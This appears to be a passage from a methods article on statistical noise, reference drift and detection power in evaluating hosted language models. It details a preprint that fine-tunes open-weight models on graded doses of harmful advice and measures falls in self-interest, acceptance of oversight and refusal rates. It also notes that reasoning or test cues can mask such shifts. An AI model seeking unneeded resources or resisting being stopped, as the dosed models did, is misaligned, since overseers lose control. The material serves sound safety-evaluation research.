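| Stray Thai or Chinese characters and errors in code (August 2025) | Release checks did not look for unexpected characters | Coverage |
| A compiler fault that sometimes dropped the likeliest next token (August 2025) | It appeared only in certain configurations, and a prompt could fail once and then work | Power and coverage |
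| Lower default reasoning effort (March 2026) | Tests showed slightly worse results, which Anthropic accepted in return for speed | Neither |
| Repeated loss of earlier reasoning (March 2026) | It affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour | Coverage |
| An instruction to write less (April 2026) | The first set of evaluations showed no decline | Probably coverage |

The routing fault shows how quickly statistical power falls when a fault affects few requests. Suppose Claude normally solves 70% of a test's problems, but only 60% when requests are misrouted. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall rate falls by 0.08 points, and detecting this with 80% power in an unpaired comparison would take about 5 million problems per reading. The misrouted share peaked at 16% on 31 August, which would lower the rate by 1.6 points and reduce the requirement to about 13,000 problems.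 Pairing would lower both requirements, but the first would still be impractically large.

Even a test of 5 million problems would not detect the fault if it ran only on unaffected servers. The share of misrouted requests never exceeded 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock and 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI, so an evaluator who used either would have tested a version of Claude almost free of the fault, under the same model name. If the first message in a conversation went to the wrong server, later messages tended to go there too. A test made up of a few long conversations could therefore miss the fault entirely or make it look far more common than it was.

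Searching for stray characters directly detects them with far fewer answers than measuring task success. If one answer in a thousand contained them and every such answer failed, a task with a 70% success rate would lose only 0.07 percentage points, and detecting that drop would take nearly 7 million problems. But a model that is working properly almost never writes Thai in reply to an English question, so a program that searched for unexpected characters would have an 80% chance of finding at least one case in about 1,600 answers. Anthropic has since added such a check before release. It has also developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

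Anthropic's 2025 report cites both causes, saying that the evaluations did not capture what users were reporting and that the company relied too much on noisy evaluations. It does not quantify either effect on the company's test scores, so outsiders cannot calculate how much each contributed.

The problems of 2026 were more clearly failures of test coverage. When a Claude Code session had been idle for an hour, the software was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, to make the session cheaper to resume. Because of a bug, it kept doing so on every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Code reviews and automated tests did not catch the bug, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Running the same tests more often would not have helped, because none of them resumed an idle session.

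The instruction to write less set a limit of 25 words between actions and, usually, 100 words in a final reply. Several weeks of testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic reversed the change four days after release.

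Low statistical power may also have contributed. Anthropic does not give the number of problems or say whether 3% means percentage points. Wang's standard error for paired comparisons on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified is 1.9 points. With that standard error, a single run would detect a three-point drop only about one time in three. A wide search through instructions and evaluations will also find some drops by chance, but the same drop appeared in two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

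The three changes of 2026 did not affect the API. A monitor that sent its requests straight to the model, as Stability Monitor does, would have correctly reported no change while users of Claude Code were getting worse results. An evaluator who wants to know what users experience has to test the product itself.

### References that drift

The same problems affect a panel of reference models. If the evaluator reaches them through an API, their providers may have updated them since the last test, which would make the stored scores out of date. In the sycophancy example, a new model at 20% was eight points above the average of nine references, short of the 9.7-point threshold. If the providers have since lowered each reference model's rate by four points, the new model is now 12 points above the average and would count as unusual, but an evaluator who used the old scores would miss this.

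Stored scores can also go out of date when the judge changes. The developers of Perspective, the scorer in the toxicity experiment above, retrain it from time to time. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used Perspective to rescore the same stored answers from 37 models on HELM, a public benchmark that was then only about six months old and adds new models as they appear. The share of toxic answers changed for 13 models, and 24 models moved in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 10.7% to 9.0%, which moved it from 35th place to 23rd. The scores of recently added models did not change, so old and new entries had not been comparable.

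Storing the answers as well as the scores lets an evaluator separate drift in the judge from drift in the service. Suppose a reference scored 12% for sycophancy in the spring. In the autumn, the current judge scores the stored answers at 15% and new answers from the same service at 11%. The judge has become stricter by three points, and the service has become less sycophantic by four. An evaluator who compared only the published figures, 12% and 11%, would see a drop of just one point.

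The safest course is to rerun the reference models whenever the target is tested, with the same questions, judge and software. Mixing the requests to all the models in random order over the same days also helps, because a fault in the evaluator's setup will then affect them all. The evaluator can keep the old scores to show how the reference models have changed. To check whether the target has changed, the evaluator can subtract the reference models' average change from the target's.

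Rerunning nine references with 470 conversations each takes 4,230 conversations. To detect changes in the scorer with less work, Pozzobon and colleagues propose rescoring a fixed control set each time a model is added to the benchmark, and rescoring everything if the control set's results change. An evaluator could check for changes in the models in a similar way, by rerunning 100 conversations with each reference. At a rate of 12%, the minimum detectable shift would be about 4 points for the average of all nine references and about 13 points for a single reference. This check would therefore detect a fairly large shift shared by the references but miss most changes in individual models.

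Dated snapshots reduce the risk as long as the provider keeps them available. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2023 that OpenAI kept them for only a few months. A snapshot also fixes only the model version, so it doesn't protect against problems like the server faults of 2025, which degraded Claude's answers without a new version.

Open-weight models make better anchors, or references that stay the same between tests. An evaluator can download the weights, keep them indefinitely, and run them each time on the same hardware with the same software and settings. If an anchor's score then changes by more than response noise can explain, the judge or the setup must have changed. The evaluator has to run the anchor themselves, because an open-weight model on someone else's servers can vary as Kimi K2 did. Keeping the software and processor fixed also matters, because even harmless changes to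 either flipped some answers in Kübler and colleagues' null tests.

Subtracting an anchor's change from the target's adds the anchor's noise to the result. With 470 conversations per reading, the minimum detectable shift is about 6 points for the target alone and about 8 after subtracting one equally well-measured anchor. Using 4,700 conversations for each of the anchor's readings brings it back to just over 6, and the extra conversations cost little if the evaluator owns the hardware.

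Results from a downloaded model don't show how the hosted references have changed, so those references still need rerunning. Changing the judge may also affect the measured rate of the behaviour differently in an old anchor and a new target, for instance if the new judge is stricter only about subtle flattery that the older model never produces. Several anchors with different rates of the behaviour, including one close to the target's, would help to show whether the new judge affects them all equally.

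## A drift test calibrated on known doses of harmful training

Outsiders who monitor a hosted model do not know how much it has changed, so they cannot check whether their test would detect a change of a given size. Jerry Kaplan avoided this problem in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, an October 2026 preprint. He altered two open-weight models by known amounts and calculated the smallest shift his test could detect.

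Kaplan fine-tuned copies of two models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on answers to 6,000 medical questions. He varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful rather than correct, which he calls the dose, from 0 to 100%. The questions, the number of examples and the training settings stayed the same at every dose, so the copies of each model differed only in the content of the answers they were trained on. Qwen can reason step by step before it answers, while Llama has no separate reasoning phase.

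The test has three parts. Thirty questions on self-interest test whether the model turns down resources, access or influence that its task does not require. Another thirty, on oversight, test whether the model accepts being stopped or modified. Each of these sixty questions comes in six wordings. The third part is 35 harmful requests, each in one wording. Every copy answers everything twice, giving up to 790 answers, and another AI model, Llama-3.3-70B, classifies each answer as aligned or not.

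Different wordings of the same question tend to get similar answers, so Kaplan resamples whole questions, keeping all the answers to each together. Treating every answer as independent would have understated the variance of some comparisons by a factor of three.

The problem is worse when a test asks a few questions many times. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) collects 400 answers per condition by asking each of eight questions 50 times. If answers to the same question have a correlation of just 0.1, those 400 answers give about as much information as 68 independent ones.

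### Null tests

As a null test, Kaplan compared the two sets of answers from each of 40 combinations of model, training and settings. The two self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. It excluded zero in one of 40 cases for oversight and none of 40 for harmful requests. Two in 40 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate from about 1% to 17%. Pooling the three parts gives three false alarms in 120, which lowers the upper limit to about 7% and is fairly good evidence that the intervals are wide enough to account for response noise.

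This null test cannot detect much else, because both sets of answers come from the same weights. Kaplan's earlier study, *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, included a null test that covered more of the setup. It used speculative decoding, in which a smaller or compressed model drafts several tokens and the full model accepts or rejects them by a rule that leaves the output statistically unchanged, so any change in quality must come from the software or the measurement. During development, this test caught two faults that would otherwise have looked like changes in quality.

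In the final run, the speculative version of Qwen2.5-7B matched the original, but the speculative version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.14 points lower than its original on a seven-point scale (95% interval −0.27 to −0.01). The study ran four null tests, so there was about a 19% chance that at least one interval would exclude zero by luck. However, the deficit was concentrated in hard problems, where the answers were also a third longer than the original model's. Kaplan therefore treats it as a real effect of his software on this model, though he could not find the cause.

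### Where the noise comes from

The classifier in the drift test scored 600 answers twice and gave the same label 98.5% of the time. Kaplan calculates that its inconsistency accounts for 2 to 16% of the variability in a comparison. Even at 16%, a perfectly consistent classifier would shrink the standard error by only about 8%, whereas doubling the number of questions would shrink it by 29%.

Most of the remaining variability is response noise. How much it would help to ask each question more often depends on the correlation between answers to the same question. For the Qwen copy trained on 100% harmful answers, with reasoning off, the classifier and response noise together account for 75% of the variance when comparing single answers. But correlation makes the variance of the average difference three times what it would be for independent answers, so these two sources account for only a quarter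 of the variance of the average difference. Unlimited repeats would shrink the standard error by about 13%. For the copy trained on 75% harmful answers, with reasoning on, Kaplan found no such correlation, so repeats would help about as much as new questions.

Kaplan argues that the classifier's biases cancel because it scores both copies, and cites the null test as evidence. But a null test compares two sets of answers of the same kind, so it cannot show whether a bias would cancel between copies that answer differently.

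In Kaplan's own results, for example, the models sometimes misread the question, such as by discussing the user's situation instead of their own, and the classifier still had to label those answers aligned or misaligned. With reasoning off, the copy trained only on correct advice scored 5.0 points higher than the unmodified Qwen on self-interest. When Kaplan excluded the misreadings, the difference fell to 2.5 points and was no longer significant.

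### The smallest detectable shift

The table gives minimum detectable shifts for comparisons in which Kaplan found little or no change. He uses the same definition as above, 2.8 standard errors.

| Comparison | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on: 75% harmful against 0% | 3.2 points | 5.7 points | 14.7 points |
| Qwen, reasoning on: harmful against correct examples in the prompt | 2.5 points | 5.2 points | 11.1 points |
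| Qwen, reasoning off: 0% harmful against unmodified | 6.5 points | 8.6 points | 23.3 points |
| Qwen, reasoning off: 25% harmful against 0% | 8.0 points | 8.7 points | 21.7 points |
| Llama: 0% harmful against unmodified | 10.8 points | 11.3 points | 19.6 points |
| Llama: prudent financial advice against correct medical advice | 8.3 points | 7.6 points | 20.5 points |

The test of harmful requests is the least sensitive because it has only 70 answers per copy, while each of the other parts has 360. The models differ in the self-interest column because they give the aligned answer at different rates. Qwen gives it about 95% of the time with reasoning on and 85% with it off, while Llama gives it about 63% of the time. The variance of a yes-or-no answer, p(1 − p), is 0.048 at 95% and 0.233 at 63%, so a model at 63% needs nearly five times as many answers for the same standard error. With 360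 independent answers per copy and no pairing, the minimum detectable shift would be 4.5 points at 95% and 10.1 points at 63%.

A smaller fall in points therefore stands out from the noise when the score is near 95%. But each point also represents a larger change in behaviour there. A fall of 3.2 points from 95% raises the share of misaligned answers by nearly two-thirds and equals 0.53 logits. A fall of 10.8 points from 63% equals only 0.44 logits, so the test of Llama is slightly more sensitive on the log-odds scale. A model at 95% also has little room to improve, so the test would barely register an improvement. Kaplan recommends writing questions on which the model's initial score is well away from both 0% and 100%.

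### Doses as positive controls

A test with no power would still pass every null test, so evaluators also need a positive control, which is a known change. Kaplan's earlier study used two versions of Qwen that skipped the later layers of the network to save time. He predicted falls of 0.59 and 1.05 points from losses he had measured before on other questions and settings. The measured falls were 1.07 and 1.67 points. The test detected both and ranked them correctly, but the earlier losses were a poor guide to their size.

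Graded doses of harmful training provide a series of controls for checking whether a test detects harmful training and puts the doses in the right order. Nobody knows how far a given dose should move the model, so these controls cannot show whether a measured fall of 30 points is the right size.

Kaplan chose self-interest and oversight after a preliminary run that tested the 100% harmful copy of Qwen on seven dispositions. The average over all seven fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while self-interest fell by about 18. When he tested self-interest again with new questions, it fell by 12 points. A smaller fall was likely, because the largest of several noisy results is usually an overestimate. The preliminary run shows that an overall score can hide a change in one disposition. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) makes a similar point with fine-tuned models that have the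 same overall rate of misalignment but different profiles.

The table below shows the main results. Falls in self-interest are relative to the copy trained on 0% harmful answers. The last two columns show how often Qwen gave harmful answers to 240 medical questions that were not in its training data.

| Harmful share | Self-interest: Qwen, reasoning on | Self-interest: Qwen, reasoning off | Self-interest: Llama | Harmful medical answers: Qwen, reasoning on | Harmful medical answers: Qwen, reasoning off |
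|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not trained | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not trained | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 | 7% | 54% |

Qwen seemed unaffected with reasoning on until harmful answers made up 90% of its training data, but with reasoning off the same weights became steadily less aligned as that share rose. The medical figures are probably too low in both settings, because the classifier recognised only 77% of answers known to be harmful.

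The doses also show why the minimum detectable shift in points is a poor measure of what a test can find. By linear interpolation between the measured doses, Qwen would reach its 3.2-point minimum at about 79% harmful with reasoning on, and its 8.0-point minimum at about 33% harmful with reasoning off. So although the minimum is smaller with reasoning on, it takes more than twice as much harmful training before the test can reliably detect a shift.

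The limit at the top of the scale accounts for only part of this. With reasoning off, the 75% copy's score fell from 87.8% to 57.4%, or 1.7 logits. With reasoning on, the 0% copy scored 96.6%, and the same fall in log-odds would lower that to about 84%. The test would easily have detected this 12-point fall, but the measured fall was 1.2 points.

Internal measurements confirm that training had changed the 75% copy. Kaplan used a method from *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026). The method finds a direction in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, that separates a trait such as power-seeking from its opposite. It then measures how far training moves the model along that direction. At 75% harmful, the power-seeking measurement had moved 71% as far as it did at 100%, and self-interest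 with reasoning off had also fallen 71% as far.

Even a little reasoning hid most of the change. Kaplan capped the reasoning at 256 tokens, which usually cut it off unfinished, and the fall at 75% harmful was 4.7 points, compared with 20.9 without reasoning in the same experiment. When 256 tokens of dots or a repeated sentence replaced the reasoning, the fall was about 15 points, compared with 23 without the filler, though the filler's effect is less certain. The reasoning was aligned about as often as the answers, so the model does not seem to have been planning misaligned behaviour and then concealing it. Reasoning may have hidden the change because the training examples contained none, and so mainly changed how the model answers directly. Kaplan has not tested this by adding reasoning to the examples.

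Other test conditions can hide harmful training too. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes, 10 to 30% of which contained a poisonous ingredient. The models showed misalignment at notable rates when questions contained cues related to the harmful recipes, and the rates rose with the share of harmful recipes. A dose series therefore calibrates a test only for the conditions the evaluator used.

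The effect of a dose also depends on which harmful examples it contains. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) traces misalignment to individual training examples and argues that sorting them into harmful and harmless is too simple. Kaplan drew his harmful answers at random, and each higher dose includes all the answers in the lower ones. A different selection of the same size might have had a larger or smaller effect on the model.

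### What the equivalence bound rules out

At the 75% harmful dose with reasoning on, the measured fall of 1.2 points has a 90% interval from −2.9 to +0.9. Kaplan takes the end furthest from zero, 2.9 points, as the equivalence bound. He uses a 90% interval because the method runs a separate test in each direction, at the 5% level, of whether the change is smaller than the limit. He reports a bound of 4.3 points for a second copy trained at the same dose with a different seed.

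The bound supports the claim that, with reasoning on, this copy is about as aligned on questions of this kind as the copy trained on correct advice. It does not show that the training left the weights' dispositions unchanged, since the same weights scored 30 points lower with reasoning off. Asking more questions with reasoning on would have narrowed the interval without revealing that drop.

Even with reasoning on, the result depends on how the evaluator treats unfinished answers. In the main experiments, Kaplan discarded answers that used up their 8,000 tokens and asked the question again, up to three times. In another experiment, he cut off the reasoning after 4,096 tokens and made the model answer. The 75% copy then scored 4.4 points below the 0% copy, a detectable fall larger than the 2.9-point bound. Answers that followed unusually long reasoning seemed somewhat less aligned, so discarding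 them may have hidden part of the change, although the evidence for this is weak.

Unanswered questions weaken another null result. Kaplan put 100 harmful medical exchanges into the prompt before each question, as if the unmodified Qwen had written them. Qwen's self-interest score stayed within 2.5 points of its score with correct examples, but it left 55 of the 790 test items unanswered, compared with none with correct examples. If Qwen had given misaligned answers to all 55, the overall rate would have been about 7 points lower.

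Ruling out a change takes about as much data as detecting one. When nothing has changed, the standard error must be at most 1.7 points to give an 80% chance of a bound within five points. A standard error of 1.7 points gives a minimum detectable shift of 4.8 points, and in the table of minimum detectable shifts, only the two self-interest comparisons with reasoning on are that sensitive. The standard error for Llama's 0% copy against the unmodified model was about 3.9 points, so even a measured difference of zero would have given a bound of more than six points. The actual bound was 8.6 points, so the result is little evidence about whether correct advice changed Llama's self-interest.

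Kaplan used five points as his threshold for "no effect" when planning the experiments, but he calculated the bounds and minimum detectable shifts only after seeing the data. Passing the five-point limit therefore doesn't count as a test fixed in advance, though readers can still judge whether 2.9 points is small enough.

In the earlier study, Kaplan did fix his limit beforehand, at 0.3 points on the seven-point scale. A 4-bit copy of Qwen passed when he combined all five kinds of question (+0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to +0.12). But on Chinese text the difference was −0.16, with a 90% interval extending to about −0.38, so the study did not rule out a loss of more than 0.3 points in Chinese. Kaplan nevertheless describes the copy as indistinguishable from the original in every domain at that resolution.

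### Correct advice or the unmodified model

Fine-tuning can change a model even when the training data are harmless, so Kaplan compares the harmful copies with the 0% copy rather than the unmodified model. With reasoning on, the unmodified Qwen refused 87% of harmful requests, the 0% copy 79%, and the 100% copy 62%. Harmful training therefore appears to lower the refusal rate by 25 points relative to the unmodified model, but by only 16 relative to the 0% copy. The preprint reports that the 100% copy complied three times as often as the unmodified model (38% against 13%). It complied only 1.8 times as often as the 0% copy.

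The gap between 87% and 79% could be noise, because it comes from only 35 requests. But with reasoning off, Qwen's 0% copy refused harmful requests 31 percentage points less often than the unmodified model, and Llama's refused them 19 points less often. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons, but they agree with earlier findings that harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals. An evaluator who compared only against the unmodified model might blame harmful data for an effect of fine-tuning in general.

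On self-interest, the choice of reference model can hide a change. With reasoning off, the unmodified Qwen scored 82.8% and the 0% copy scored 87.8%. The 25% copy scored about 83.1%, 4.7 points below the 0% copy but slightly above the unmodified model. The 50% copy scored 15 points below the 0% copy and 10 below the unmodified model. The misread answers account for some of the gap between the two references.

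The unmodified model is the right reference for a company that only wants to know how its fine-tuned copy differs from the original. To find out whether questionable training data caused a difference, the company also needs a second copy, fine-tuned on the same amount of data with the questionable part replaced. Kaplan recommends testing all three models.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) had already used matched copies of this kind. It compared versions of GPT-4o trained on correct and incorrect advice, with three seeds for each, and found broad misalignment only after incorrect advice. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned copies of four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on either harmful advice about extreme sports or harmless answers to the same questions, again with three seeds. The copies trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers 7.4 to 26.4% of the time,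 compared with at most 0.46% for the others.

The control matters even more for internal measurements. In Nghiem and colleagues' experiment, harmless training moved the activations up to 72% as far as harmful training did. In Kaplan's study, training on correct medical advice shifted Qwen's power-seeking measurement, and the shift was about twice as large as the further shift from harmful content. Yet the copy trained on 0% harmful content did not behave more selfishly. A large internal shift from the unmodified model is therefore weak evidence of harm.

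The two copies also have to match in every other respect. Kaplan repeated the comparison with financial advice, and risky advice lowered self-interest scores by 6 points on Qwen with reasoning on and by 41 on Llama. But researchers had released only the risky answers, so he had another AI model write the prudent ones. He matched the two sets in length and tone, but other differences in style could have contributed to the drops. The Qwen result is also no longer significant once the misread answers are excluded.

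### Differences between servers and training runs

Kaplan ran the unmodified model in every session as an anchor. With reasoning on, Qwen's self-interest score varied by up to about 3 points between rented servers, which is as large as the smallest shift the test is supposed to detect. In one comparison, the unmodified model scored 2.8 points lower on a later server than on the original one (95% interval −5.6 to −0.3). The difference almost disappeared when Kaplan excluded the answers the classifier had misread, so the classifier may be partly responsible.

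With reasoning on, the 75% harmful copy and its 0% reference ran on different servers, and the published interval for the null result does not account for this. If the server added a standard deviation of 2 points to the difference, the standard error would rise from 1.1 to 2.3 points. The minimum detectable shift would then rise from 3.2 to about 6.5 points, and the equivalence bound from 2.9 to about 5 points. The falls of 9 points or more at higher doses are too large for a 3-point server difference to explain. The comparisons with reasoning off do not have this problem.

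In metrology, "drift" means a slow change in the measuring instrument, and NIST's *Drift* recommends designs that reduce its effect on comparisons. For example, an evaluator could test the reference, then the target twice, then the reference again, so that a steady change affects both averages equally. Differences between servers may not be steady, so it is safer to run both copies on the same server at the same time, as Kaplan did in his later experiments.

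Some variation may remain even then. Setting the reasoning limit to zero gives Qwen the same prompt as switching reasoning off. Yet the 75% harmful copy scored 30.4 points lower on self-interest than the 0% copy in the main experiment, 20.9 points lower in the reasoning-limit experiment, and 22.9 points lower in the filler experiment. The 75% copy scored about 6 points higher in the reasoning-limit experiment than in the main one, and the 0% copy scored about 3 points lower. If both experiments collected the same number of answers, response noise would typically make two such results differ by about 4 points, so a gap of 9.5 is surprisingly large. The change was large in all three experiments, but its size is less certain than it would appear from any one of them.

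Seed noise is harder to assess because only three of the trained copies were repeated with another seed. With reasoning on, the two 75% copies of Qwen differed by 1.1 points on self-interest and the two 100% copies by 0.3. Llama's two 100% copies fell by 30.6 and 25.3 points. All three gaps are within the noise of the test, but one pair per condition is too few to rule out a seed standard deviation of several points. The internal measurements varied more clearly between seeds, by up to about 20% of the full shift on some traits, while changing the test prompts moved them by only 1 to 3%.

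Each model has only one 0% copy, which serves as the reference for every dose. If that copy's seed made Qwen 3 points more aligned than usual with reasoning off, every harmful copy would appear 3 points worse by comparison. The fall of 4.7 points at 25% harmful could then be mostly an error in the reference. The steady decline from 25% to 100% would remain, because an error in a shared reference moves every dose by the same amount. Training several 0% copies would reduce this error in every comparison, so an evaluator with a limited budget should do that before adding more doses.

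The results come from a single-author preprint and cover only two models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters. Larger models may respond differently to the same doses. To check the classifier, Kaplan labelled only 20 answers and an AI assistant labelled only 60. AI judges also rated the questions about 6 out of 7 for how likely they were to come from a test. Kaplan found no link between how test-like a question looked and how much the answers to it changed, but he did not study a model that deliberately hides a change when it recognises a test.

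## What evaluators should report about their references

Readers of an evaluation report need to know whether the test would have detected a change large enough to matter. Suppose a reader is worried about rises of ten points or more, and the report states only that a new model's sycophancy rate does not differ significantly from that of earlier models. That statement could describe a test against the panel's range or a test against the model's own predecessor. In the nine-model example, with 470 conversations per model, the test against the panel's range would detect a ten-point rise in an otherwise typical model about 55% of the time. The test against the predecessor, starting from a rate of 19%, would detect it about 95% of the time.

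A reader can work this out from the standard error of the difference and the number of reference models, but many reports give only a score and a "±" figure.

### What a "±" covers

In the nine-model example, an evaluator could truthfully print the panel's average in any of these ways:

| Printed result | Meaning of the "±" |
|---|---|
| 12% ± 1.3 | Standard error of the average across the nine models |
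| 12% ± 1.5 | Standard error of one model's score, from 470 conversations |
| 12% ± 2.9 | 95% margin for one model's score |
| 12% ± 4.0 | Standard deviation of the nine scores |
| 12% ± 9.7 | 95% prediction interval for one further model |

A new model at 20% is eight points above the average. This gap is six times the first figure but smaller than the last, so a reader who guesses the wrong meaning will reach the wrong conclusion. Reruns of a fixed question set or retrained copies of one model would give different figures.

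Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on MedHELM, a suite of 35 medical benchmarks, and published a minimum detectable shift for each benchmark. For NoteExtract, which tests whether a model can extract specific information from a care plan, they report 0.009 ± 0.011 on a scale of 0 to 1. Their formula shows that the "±" is the standard deviation across pairs of models, so the benchmark is much more sensitive for some pairs than for others. It cannot be a margin of error in the usual sense, because the range would include negative values and a detectable shift cannot be negative.

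Mixing up two kinds of standard deviation can also distort a study's main finding. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, tested three hosted models on 150 tasks that require calling software tools. They ran each model ten times at temperature zero, then five times with each of four harmless changes to the prompt, such as removing extra spaces. They report typical standard deviations of 10 to 19 points for the prompt changes and 0.3 to 1.1 points for the reruns, and conclude that the prompt changes matter 11 to 58 times as much as rerunning.

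But the figures for prompt changes describe differences on single tasks, while those for reruns describe differences in the whole score. A score averaged over 150 tasks varies about a twelfth as much as the result on one task. The study's appendix gives the rerun figures for single tasks, which are about 4 to 11 points. On that scale, changing the prompt produced between 1 and 4.4 times as much variation as rerunning it, depending on the model. No model's average score moved by more than two points between wordings. The study advises evaluators to spend their budget on varying prompts rather than on repeats, but for one of the three models, Llama 3.3 70B, the two sources of noise were about equal.

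### Official guidance

In February 2026, NIST published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which demonstrated hierarchical models on 22 language models. The report distinguishes two things that a benchmark score can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in the benchmark, and generalised accuracy is how well it would do on all questions of the same kind.

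Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy have different error bars. Suppose a model gets half the questions on a 198-question test right 90% of the time and the other half right 50% of the time. With ten answers per question, the standard error is 0.9 points for benchmark accuracy and 1.7 points for generalised accuracy, because only generalised accuracy is subject to question noise. According to NIST, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A claim that one model is more sycophantic than another usually concerns conversations in general, so the wider error bar applies.

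The NIST method separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question, and two reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard show why this helps. Language models averaged about 83% on the two tasks. On "Penguins in a Table", they were fairly consistent on each question but varied more from question to question, while on "Formal Fallacies" they were less consistent on each question. If an evaluator publishes both parts of the variation, readers can tell whether more repeats or more questions would improve the estimate. Neither part measures the spread between models. An evaluator could calculate that spread from the method's capability estimates for each model, but would still have to justify the choice of models.

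NIST's other document, AI 800-2, sets out practices for automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. NIST does not appear to have issued a final version, and guidance from July 2026 still cites the draft. The draft has sections on choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The announcement does not mention variation among reference models.

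That guidance is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The Network, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan, advises outside evaluators to:

- choose the number of questions by calculating statistical power, where possible
- ask each question more than once
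- report standard errors or intervals
- keep full logs, with the model version, provider and settings.

It also says baselines should be "statistically robust", which comes closest to addressing reference noise, but its example of a baseline is human performance.

The Network's advice does not cover how to interpret results. It also excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, so it does not formally cover sycophancy. The Network recommends that evaluators check for a faulty service by comparing their results with the developer's published scores and investigating substantial discrepancies. But it does not explain how to calculate how large a discrepancy must be to justify investigation, which depends on the noise in both scores.

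### Noise figures in published benchmarks

Bedi and colleagues come closest to giving readers what they need. For each MedHELM benchmark, they calculate the minimum detectable shift for every pair of models, at 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, and average the results. The averages run from 0.7 points for MedDialog, which tests summaries of medical conversations, to 9.2 points for RaceBias, which tests whether models recognise racial bias in medical answers. A hospital comparing two models can see that a five-point difference would be meaningful on MedDialog but unconvincing on RaceBias.

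Bedi and colleagues say these figures support the significance of the differences they found between models. But the figures depend on the number of questions and the noise, and hardly at all on how far apart the models scored, so they cannot support significance alone. A reader has to compare each difference with the figure for that benchmark. The figures also apply to a comparison of two particular models, so they cannot show whether a tenth model would be unusual among the nine.

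*DecoyCount* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models can count objects in 1,586 images that invite a wrong answer, such as six bottles in packaging printed with "24". The researchers ran six models three times with each of three kinds of prompt. The standard deviation between runs, pooled over these 18 combinations, was 0.70 points. They treat two single runs as different only if the gap exceeds 1.96 × √2 × 0.70, which they give as 1.93 points. A true shift of that size would be detected only half the time, and the minimum detectable shift is about 2.8 points. They acknowledge that the standard deviation covers variation between answers but not differences in implementation. It also excludes variation from the choice of images.

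A single noise figure is also easy to apply to the wrong comparison. Zhang and colleagues measure how much a hint about the right way to count improves accuracy, then test whether giving a model code-execution tools changes that improvement. This comparison uses four scores, so it is noisier than a comparison of two. They ran the tests once with tools and averaged three runs without them. If the pooled noise applies to these models, that design raises the threshold from 1.93 to about 2.2 points. With tools, the improvement grew by 2.6 points for GPT-6 Sol and 2.5 for Claude Opus 5.5, both only just above the threshold.

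Zhang and colleagues also report that noise varied widely across models and prompts. The gap between the highest and lowest of three runs ranged from 0.19 to 2.47 points (a factor of 13) according to their text, but from 0.07 to 2.52 (a factor of 36) in their table. Much of this variation could be chance, because three runs give a poor estimate of a standard deviation. Even if the true value were 0.70 everywhere, the largest of 18 estimates would typically be about 1.3 and the smallest about 0.15. The actual figures were 1.26 and 0.04, so it was sensible to pool the estimates, as they did. Kimi K3 may be noisier than the others, since its pooled standard deviation across three conditions is 1.1 points, compared with 0.6 for the other five models.

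Other noise estimates have relied on even less evidence. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) bases its estimate on two runs, between which 221 of 4,116 results (5.4%) changed. The paper notes that a temporary fault during one run would look the same as ordinary randomness. *SPRING-5*, which compares methods of rewriting tool documentation, first estimated noise using only the cases where a method happened to leave the text unchanged. That estimate suggested that one model was less than half as noisy as another, but direct measurement did not support this. *SPRING-5* recommends running the same unchanged documentation repeatedly. Evaluators who rely on cases that happened to be unchanged should at least report how many there were.

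A noise figure also needs a rule for turning it into a conclusion. Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboards*, use three verdicts when each version has at least two runs:

- "Effect" means that the difference between the averages exceeds the sum of the two ranges, where each range is the gap between the best and worst run of one version.
- "Suggestive" means that the difference fails that test but is significant at the 5% level in a Welch test, a t-test that allows the two versions to differ in their noise.
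- "No result" covers everything else.

They label any comparison with only one run per version "unreplicated". They dismissed an apparent improvement of 18.7 points under the rule for an effect because the runs had a spread of 20.3 points.

The rule rarely raises a false alarm, but it misses many real changes. With five runs of each version, it has an 80% chance of returning "effect" only when the true difference is about 5.8 standard deviations of a single run. The Welch test has the same chance of detecting a difference of about 2. Adding runs makes the rule less sensitive, because the range grows with each one. "Suggestive" therefore covers many changes that an ordinary test would detect reliably.

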